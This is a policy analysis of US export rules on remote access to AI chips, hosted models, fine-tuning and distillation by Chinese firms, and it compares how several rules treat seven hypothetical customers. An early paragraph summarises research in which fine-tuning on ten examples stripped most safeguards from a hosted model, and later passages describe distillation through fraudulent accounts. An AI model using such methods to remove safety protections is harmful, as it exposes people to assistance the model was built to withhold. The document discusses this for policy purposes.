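BIS could instead exempt access to hosted models unless the customer can change the model or run its own code. The Chengdu company's current access would be exempt. It would count if the developer let the company fine-tune the model on the company's own programs, even if the developer kept the resulting weights.

Safety is one argument for treating fine-tuning differently from ordinary prompting. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove most of the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, using only ten training examples and spending less than $0.20. Providers can screen training data and test the finished model, but the result shows that a customer may be able to get a fine-tuned model to help with requests the original would have refused.

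But fine-tuning is a poor measure of how much computing a customer uses. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly four hours on a single H100 at 40 percent utilization. The Chengdu company's ordinary prompts would use more than that in five minutes. If the purpose is to limit computing, BIS should count the few hours of fine-tuning and not treat all of the customer's later prompts as a rental of the cluster.

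In 2025, BIS's security standards for validated data centers accepted both fine-tuning and inference as narrow enough uses of an interface to the weights. That makes sense for preventing theft, because neither service needs to let the customer copy the weights. But fine-tuning can give the customer a more useful model, which a security rule wouldn't measure.

Customers can also get some of the benefits of fine-tuning without it. The Chengdu company could put examples of its own code and long instructions into every prompt. That uses more computing than fine-tuning once and then sending short prompts, so a definition that penalized fine-tuning could encourage customers to use more chips.

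"Running code" needs a careful definition too. Many hosted models can write a short program and run it on the provider's computers, for example to add up a column of figures. That program usually runs on an ordinary processor, not an AI chip. A rule that covered any customer able to run code would cover users of nearly every modern chatbot. The rule would work better if it covered only customers who can run programs of their choice on controlled chips, which is very close to the usual meaning of infrastructure as a service.

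### Counting the customer's share

BIS could count hosted use the same way as a rental, by working out how much computing each customer is responsible for. This would treat similar customers alike, so a Chinese company that rents chips to run an open-weight model would have no reason to switch to a hosted model just to avoid the threshold.

At 10 billion tokens a day, the Chengdu company alone would be under the limit. But if BIS adds customers' usage together, 33 Chinese companies each using a billion tokens a day would put a data center over the limit, on the same assumptions. The American developer would have to track its combined Chinese traffic, and could need to apply for a license or turn customers away because of prompts from unrelated companies.

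The developer already has most of the records it needs because it bills by the token. It also knows how many active parameters the model has and how busy its chips are. The German operator knows neither, so it would have to trust the developer's figure. Developers treat those details as trade secrets, and as the table shows, an outsider's guess could be wrong by a factor of 40.

A chip often works on requests from many customers at once, and a developer has several reasonable ways to divide the computing among them. A prompt token usually takes less chip time than a generated one, and a stored prompt takes less still. Some models also write thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short answer, so the amount of text the customer sees is a poor measure of the computing used. BIS could publish a standard conversion from tokens to TPP, but it would have to update the conversion for each new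 model. It would be easier for BIS to let developers divide the chip time by their own method and audit the results.

Even an accurate count would measure the wrong thing for some purposes. If the developer releases a new model that is just as good with half the active parameters, the Chengdu company's count falls by half, even though it gets the same help. Someone who needs one good answer about a weapon also uses almost no computing.

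### Controlling access by capability

The most direct way to deal with that last customer is to control access to particular models. BIS could require a license before any restricted-country company uses a model that passes certain tests, such as one for finding and exploiting software flaws without help. The Chengdu company might then need a license for even one prompt to the developer's best model, but not for a billion prompts to a weaker one.

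BIS could instead use the capability proxy from entry 4E091, 10²⁶ training operations, and apply it to queries sent to a model as well as exports of its weights. This would be simple to administer, but it would also cover any Chinese shop's customer service bot that used a model above that threshold, and it would go out of date like any other fixed compute threshold.

Tests of what a model can do are more relevant, and a hosted provider is in a much better position to run them than a company that rents out bare machines. If the Chengdu company only wants help with billing software, the provider could also give it a restricted version that refuses requests to attack networks, and BIS could exempt that version. The provider would have to show that its safeguards are hard to evade, which is difficult, and the safeguards would have to block misuse without stopping honest programmers from fixing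 security flaws.

A capability test would miss a company that uses large amounts of a less capable model, for example to produce propaganda. It would also do little where an open-weight model can do the same job, because the company could download that model instead. It would probably need a new legal basis too, because BIS's authority over the Frankfurt chips doesn't let it license every prompt sent to a model in Virginia. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act might give it that power.

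### Distillation

The Chengdu company could also use the answers to train its own model. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, saves the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The developer still needs chips for that training, but it avoids much of the work of producing good examples.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Distillation is common in the industry and isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended it as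 a standard technique in talks in July 2026.

People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The two sides may disagree partly because they are trying to explain different things. Training on a stronger model's answers can save a developer months of work, but the developer still needs a good model to start with.

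DeepSeek's own work supports both points. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with DeepSeek's R1 model, to train smaller open-weight models. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters did much better on reasoning tests than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning alone. But DeepSeek also concluded that going beyond the current limits of AI might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so the paper doesn't show whether the company copied an American one.

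Producing the answers needed for distillation takes little computing. If each of those 800,000 examples had been 5,000 tokens long, the total would have been 4 billion tokens. A model with 100 billion active parameters could generate them in a month on the equivalent of about three H100s at 10 percent utilization.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes a much larger effort. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. If each exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, the total would be about 80 billion tokens. Processing them over 90 days would take about 330,000 TPP for all three companies together, less than 3 percent of the November threshold.

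A threshold based on the amount of computing used would therefore miss nearly all distillation, unless BIS set it low enough to cover a medium-sized office's use. Exempting hosted models would also miss it, as would requiring a license only for fine-tuning, because the customer needs only prompts and answers. A license requirement based on capability would cover distillation if the model being copied were capable enough. But customers who lie to open an account probably won't apply for a license, so the requirement would work only if the provider could identify them.

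The provider has the best evidence because it can look for hundreds of accounts that send similar prompts, share payment details or ask for step-by-step answers across an unusual range of subjects. The German data center operator and the company that sold it the chips can't see any of that.

### The limits that developers already set

The Chengdu company can't openly buy access from Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither supports customers in mainland China. Those restrictions are company policy and don't depend on whether section 744.24 applies.

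Anthropic also looks at ownership. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025), it barred organizations more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it doesn't support, wherever those organizations operate. It said some companies had used subsidiaries in other countries to get access, and it listed distillation among its concerns. If the Chengdu company set up a wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore, that subsidiary would be barred too.

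Anthropic's rules are similar to BIS's headquarters test but not identical. Suppose three Chinese companies each own 20 percent of a Singaporean start-up. Their combined 60 percent stake seems to make the start-up ineligible under Anthropic's rules, but it may have no ultimate parent in China, in which case BIS's test wouldn't count it. BIS's test also doesn't count a German carmaker's engineers in Shanghai, but Anthropic doesn't support customers there.

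OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries and territories, which leaves out mainland China and Hong Kong. In June 2024 it warned developers in unsupported places that it would start blocking their API traffic on July 9. A location check is easy to automate, but a customer can evade it by sending requests through a server in another country. Other sellers of the same models may have their own rules. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its cloud, said at the time that eligible customers in China could keep using them through data centers outside China.

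A developer can change its own rules at any time, and it gives up revenue by enforcing them while its competitors may not enforce theirs. A legal requirement would apply to all American developers equally. For distillation, the most useful requirement would be to verify who owns and pays for large or suspicious accounts, and to share the names of fraudulent ones with other providers. BIS could write that requirement without deciding how many TPP a prompt uses, but it would need authority over the service as well as the chips.

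## How each definition treats the same seven customers

Seven customers show where the definitions disagree. All but the last rent bare machines outside the United States and China:

- A research group at a Chinese university rents one server, with 8 H100s, in Japan.
- The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese game company rents 100 H100s in Singapore.
- A Chinese AI lab rents 2,000 GB200s from one operator in Malaysia.
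- The same lab instead rents 500 H100s from each of four unlinked operators, none of them in the five countries with their own license requirement.
- A Chinese online retailer rents 5,000 H100s in Japan and uses them only for product recommendations.
- A German start-up, in which a Chinese fund has a 20 percent stake, rents 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt.
- A software company in Chengdu sends 10 billion tokens a day to an American developer's hosted model in Frankfurt.

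If the aim is to limit large-scale AI development by restricted-country companies and leave everyone else alone, only the AI lab's computing should need a license, whether it comes from one operator or four. In the table, "wrongly" marks results that fail this test. The 2024 proposal would have required a report instead of a license. The columns for the two bills assume that the Secretary of Commerce has found a serious risk in the use of these chips and that BIS requires a license for everyone the bill then covers.

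| Customer | 2024 reporting proposal | May 2025 statement | AI Diffusion Rule | House bill | Senate bill | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group, 8 H100s | No | No | No | Yes, wrongly | Yes, wrongly | No, unless pooled |
| Game subsidiary, 100 H100s | No | No | No | Yes, wrongly | Yes, wrongly | No, unless pooled |
| AI lab, 2,000 GB200s | No, wrongly | No, wrongly | No, wrongly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
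| AI lab, 4 × 500 H100s | No, wrongly | No, wrongly | No, wrongly | Yes | Yes | No, wrongly |
| Retailer, 5,000 H100s | No | No | No | Yes, wrongly | Yes, wrongly | No |
| German start-up, 1,000 H100s | No | No | No | Yes, wrongly | No | No |
| Hosted-model buyer | No | No | No | Possibly, wrongly | No | Probably not |

The 2024 proposal does not cover the lab because the lab's cluster is too small. The 2,000 GB200s have a top speed of about 5 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations a second, a twentieth of what Executive Order 14110 required, and at 40 percent utilization they would need 19 months to reach 10²⁶ operations. The May 2025 statement would matter only if someone knew that the lab's model was for weapons or military intelligence.

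Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the Malaysian operator would have needed a license for that many chips whether its tenant was the lab or a Malaysian bank. The table entry is "no" because the license requirement did not depend on the lab.

Neither bill counts chips, so both cover the lab however it divides its order, as well as the university's single server. BIS would surely write narrower rules than the House bill allows, but the table shows how much of that narrowing Congress would leave to BIS.

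The November 2026 rule comes closest to the aim, with one clear omission. It may also cover some customers it shouldn't, depending on whether BIS adds together the chips that different customers rent. Suppose the Japanese operator already rents 750 H100s to other Chinese companies. The university's eight-chip server would bring the total to 758, which exceeds the threshold by 656 TPP, less than a twentieth of one chip's TPP. If BIS combines customers, the operator would then need a license because of a research group that pays it about $960 a day, at $5 per chip-hour.

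The table omits the January 2026 license conditions because they apply only to chips in China. If all seven customers used licensed H200s in Shenzhen, the seller would have to give BIS the names of the university, the game subsidiary, the lab and the retailer. It would not have to name the German start-up, and probably not the Chengdu company.

### Judged by the rules for buying chips

BIS calls its November control "a logical extension of existing controls", by which it means the license requirement for shipping chips to companies from restricted countries. The results look worse if the aim is to treat renting chips like buying them.

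| Customer | Aggregate TPP | License needed if it buys the chips? | License needed if it rents them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | 0.13 million | Yes | No |
| Game subsidiary | 1.6 million | Yes | No |
| AI lab, one operator | 80 million | Yes | Yes |
| AI lab, four operators | 31.7 million | Yes | No |
| Retailer | 79 million | Yes | No |
| German start-up | 15.8 million | No | No |

The last column applies section 744.24 without pooling. Of the five rentals by restricted-country companies, the rule requires a license for one, so by this aim the other four are wrong omissions. The game subsidiary is the clearest case. Because the hardware requirement also covers subsidiaries abroad, as the law-firm note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) points out, Nvidia needs a license to sell the subsidiary one H100 in Singapore, while a local operator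 can rent it a hundred. (The operator may need a license to bring new chips into Singapore, but that would be so with any tenant.)

Strict parity would be a poor aim, though. It would cover the university's server, which is useless for training a leading model. Renting also differs from selling because an operator can cut off a tenant's access, which a seller can't do to a buyer. BIS evidently didn't want strict parity either, since it chose a threshold and excluded recommenders.

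Omitting the Chengdu company is a mistake only if the aim is to stop distillation or to control who uses the most capable models. Counting chips would not serve either purpose well.

### What keeps ordinary customers out

A minimum size exempts the university and the game subsidiary without anyone asking what they do, and it saves their operators from having to apply for a license. BIS estimates that its standard application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete, a figure it repeats in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), a rule on another subject. An operator must also find out who owns the customer, keep records, perhaps hire a lawyer, and wait for an answer while the customer looks elsewhere, which for a tenant that wants one server for a week amounts to a refusal.

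The drawback of the minimum is that it misses the lab's divided order. With 500 H100s at each of four operators, the lab can perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations a year at 40 percent utilization, more than seven times what DeepSeek-V3 took to train. It could also replace its whole Malaysian cluster with seven unlinked sites of 286 GB200s, each with about 11.4 million TPP, just under the threshold. Splitting the work this way would mainly slow large training runs.

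BIS could reduce that drawback by asking for notice below the licensing threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception worked partly this way. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal publishing service, the recipient had to certify that it met the terms, and BIS had to receive that certificate within 30 days of the shipment. Any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, also needed advance notice. Each of the lab's four orders is more than twice that size. A notice about chips wouldn't have identified the tenant, but with a similar notice about tenants, BIS would see the same lab four times. It would receive no notice about the university or the game subsidiary. Operators that need no license would have to file more paperwork, and foreign governments might object to their companies sending customer names to Washington.

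The headquarters test does not cover the German start-up, and an operator can usually apply it with public records. But the location of a company's headquarters is weak evidence of who influences it. If the start-up trained a model on behalf of its Chinese investor, the computing would be "for" a restricted-country company, so it would count. If it trained the model for its own use and later gave the investor a copy of the weights, section 744.24 wouldn't apply, because the investor never received any computing.

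A 20 percent stake also falls below the threshold in BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The rule therefore wouldn't cover the start-up even if the Chinese fund were listed, and BIS has suspended it through January 10, 2027. Counting every company with a 20 percent Chinese shareholder would close the gap in the headquarters test, but it would also cover firms whose investors have no say over the computing and never see a model.

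The ownership checks that BIS expects will reveal the fund's investment to the start-up's operator. The operator needs no license, but it does need to ask who directs the work and who will receive the model, and it should keep a record of the answers. A nervous operator might prefer a tenant without a Chinese investor and so wrongly exclude the start-up, which no text requires.

Without the exclusion for recommenders, the retailer's 79 million TPP would be more than six times the threshold. The exclusion works as long as the retailer keeps its promise, but moving more than 757 of its 5,000 chips, about 15 percent, to other work would put the site over the threshold. The retailer could do that in an afternoon, and an operator of bare machines would have to notice the change from power use and traffic. Excluding a use therefore requires continuous checking, whereas an operator can count chips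 once and look up a headquarters in an hour.

Making the license requirement depend on knowledge helps less than one might expect. Suppose an engineer at the lab tells one of the four operators about the other three. The operator now knows about all 2,000 chips, but it still needs no license because its own site supplies only 7.9 million TPP. The omission comes from counting each site separately, so more knowledge wouldn't fix it.

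The standard protects honest operators that a customer has deceived, but nobody can say exactly when a suspicion becomes knowledge. An operator can remove the doubt by refusing the customer. Operators might turn down the game subsidiary's $12,000 a day if they have to work out whether it is buying for someone else.

### Protecting operators that check their customers

A safe harbor would let operators know in advance which checks are enough. BIS's summary of the November rule requires "robust due diligence" but doesn't list checks that would protect an operator whose tenant later turned out to have lied.

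BIS has a precedent in its program for validated data centers, which it created in 2024, before the AI Diffusion Rule added quotas to it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains that an operator meets strict requirements once, and US exporters can then ship to it under a general authorization without a license for every order. According to a copy of the regulation on the trade-rules website CustomsMobile, the operator needs a record of, or a credible plan for, good physical, computer and staff security at large data centers, compliance with US export law, and respect for human rights. The company, its parents and subsidiaries, and their staff in their professional roles must have no ties to military or military-intelligence users.

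Those terms suit a company that runs many large sites. The Malaysian operator might find them worth meeting for a cluster of 2,000 GB200s. An operator with 500 H100s and one Chinese tenant would probably turn the tenant away rather than meet them, so a safe harbor this demanding would favor the biggest cloud companies.

BIS offered weaker and more temporary protection in its May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that, until further notice from BIS, the guidance didn't require bona fide data center operators to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of chips. This helped operators who had received chips while the law was unclear. But it only protected them from the consequences of that guidance, and only if their activities were otherwise consistent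 with the EAR. The lab's Malaysian operator therefore can't safely use it to avoid the November rule's February 2027 deadline.

BIS's January 2026 conditions for China put more responsibility on the exporter. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* notes that the certification about prohibited users and uses covers people with remote access as well as direct recipients. The exporter is therefore vouching for people with whom it has no direct contract. A safe harbor would instead let the exporter rely on the operator's checks if those met a published standard.

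A modest version might require an operator to identify each tenant's ultimate parent, ask whether the tenant is passing the computing on, keep a record of assigned chips, and check again when the contract or ownership changes. In return, BIS would not penalize the operator for a tenant's lie that it couldn't reasonably have detected. The German start-up would benefit most, because its operator could record the fund's stake and keep serving it.

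Under a safe harbor, a front company with its paperwork in order can pass the checks, and after that the operator has little reason to keep asking questions. The lab wouldn't need a front company, because it splits its order among four operators. All four could carry out every check properly and get truthful answers, and the lab would still have its 2,000 H100s. Only someone who could compare the operators' records would see the whole order.

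### Proposals for a narrower trigger

Researchers were looking for a narrow trigger well before BIS chose one. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, a two-part 2023 article by CSET researchers and colleagues, set out options. Heim and Egan's proposal from the same year would cut off only the lab, and only if it were on the Entity List and used more than 10²⁶ operations.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines the provider's role in more detail. It describes cloud companies as intermediaries between governments and AI developers that would secure computing and models, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and enforce rules. A provider would use details such as the number of chips and how they communicate to estimate how much computing a job used and whether it was large-scale training. The paper covers the oversight of advanced AI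 generally, so its method doesn't start from a customer's nationality.

This approach would ignore the university and the game subsidiary. It would distinguish the lab's Malaysian training run from the retailer's recommendations better than a chip count does. It would be less reliable for the lab's four smaller orders, particularly if the lab used some of them to generate training data, which looks like ordinary inference. It would also be difficult for operators that rent out bare machines and have promised not to look inside them.

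The Senate's December 2025 Remote Access Security Act narrows the trigger by user and service. It excludes the German start-up and the Chengdu company, which the House bill might cover. It sets no minimum size. If BIS added the November threshold when it wrote the regulations, the trigger would also exclude the university, the game subsidiary and the lab's four orders.

To keep the lab under the licensing requirement, BIS would have to total each customer's computing across operators, as the AI Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception did for purchases. For rentals, BIS could make each tenant certify how much computing its whole corporate group rents abroad. If the lab answered truthfully, its total would be 31.7 million TPP at all four operators. Lying would at least create evidence against it, though a U.S. penalty may not deter a Beijing company that already expects to lose access.

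Proposals made in 2026 can reach BIS more directly, because it is still taking comments on its rule. Morrison Foerster singled out two features for comment, the threshold and the way BIS adds computing together, and these determine how the rule treats the university and the divided lab.

### The first weeks of the November 2026 rule

The rule was 16 days old on December 5, and operators with existing Chinese customers still had more than two months to get a license. Most of the early evidence is therefore about shipments, loans and contracts, not the computing that Chinese companies have lost.

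SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind *No Red Flags*, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. That is about five times the likely cost of ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster. The total combines cancellations with delays, and a project waiting for a license may still go ahead in March. The rule also may not have caused every cancellation after November 19, since Congress was pressing Nvidia about smuggling in the same weeks.

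Suppliers reacted more broadly than section 744.24 requires. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. Nanos and colleagues cite a similar report from Chosun Biz, a South Korean outlet, and add that Dell and Supermicro, two server makers, have reportedly told customers in the region that they can't ship servers already on order. The AIAIAI.FYI summary gives December 21 as the deadline for finishing shipments already in transit.

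All four countries are among the five for which BIS has a separate license requirement, which applies regardless of who the tenant is. The halt is therefore mostly evidence about that requirement and suppliers' caution, and provides little evidence about whether BIS chose a good definition of remote access. A Malaysian hospital group waiting for servers would face the same delay as the AI lab, and if it used a local operator, the rule would give it no exemption for having no Chinese customers.

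Another report that Nanos and colleagues relay shows the effect on Chinese tenancies more clearly. Some operators with Chinese customers are reportedly looking for buyers for their Nvidia chips, and lenders have paused financing for such projects. Selling may be difficult because a transfer within any of the five listed countries can now need a license too. The easiest buyer is therefore a company headquartered in the United States, which is exempt from the requirement if BIS gets the necessary reports. If many operators sell to such companies, one early result of the rule could be to shift ownership of chips in Southeast Asia from local companies to American ones.

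Malaysia has the most to lose among the host countries that reporters have described. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026), and investors and lenders are now reassessing the risks in Johor, the state next to Singapore, and elsewhere. That figure measures Malaysia's exposure, not its losses. Some of the money is for customers with no connection to China, and investors had committed it before the rule existed.

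BIS has given host governments a reason to cooperate even if they dislike the rule. Besides import restrictions, it says it may give countries that tolerate evasion a lower standing in the US export control system and add the foreign companies involved to the Entity List. Chow reported in 2026 that Beijing has denounced US chip curbs as a threat to global supply chains. Beijing could itself soften the effect on Chinese developers by letting in more of the H200s that BIS has already approved.

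Smuggling makes it harder to estimate what the rule will do. Nanos and colleagues say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about a million H100s if each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, or fewer newer chips, which use more power each. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first, so the gap points to trade through other countries.

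That trade includes ordinary servers, which need no license. But the servers coming through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much. This is good evidence that the indirect trade in AI servers is large, but weaker evidence of its exact size. A Chinese lab that can get smuggled chips at home has less need to rent in Malaysia, and a rule about data centers abroad does nothing to stop smuggling.

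The larger claims about Chinese AI are still predictions. According to the AIAIAI.FYI summary, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs may shift to training in China and running inference overseas. That shift would fit the threshold, because a lab can split inference across small sites more easily than a training run. It would depend on labs getting enough chips into China for training.

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access to Nvidia chips entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development" (November 2026). The rule doesn't cut off access entirely, because BIS may grant some licenses, Chinese companies can still rent inside the United States, and smaller rentals abroad remain lawful.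 For example, the AI lab in the table could give up its Malaysian cluster and rent from its four unlinked operators without any of them needing a license, and it would keep about 40 percent of the computing speed.
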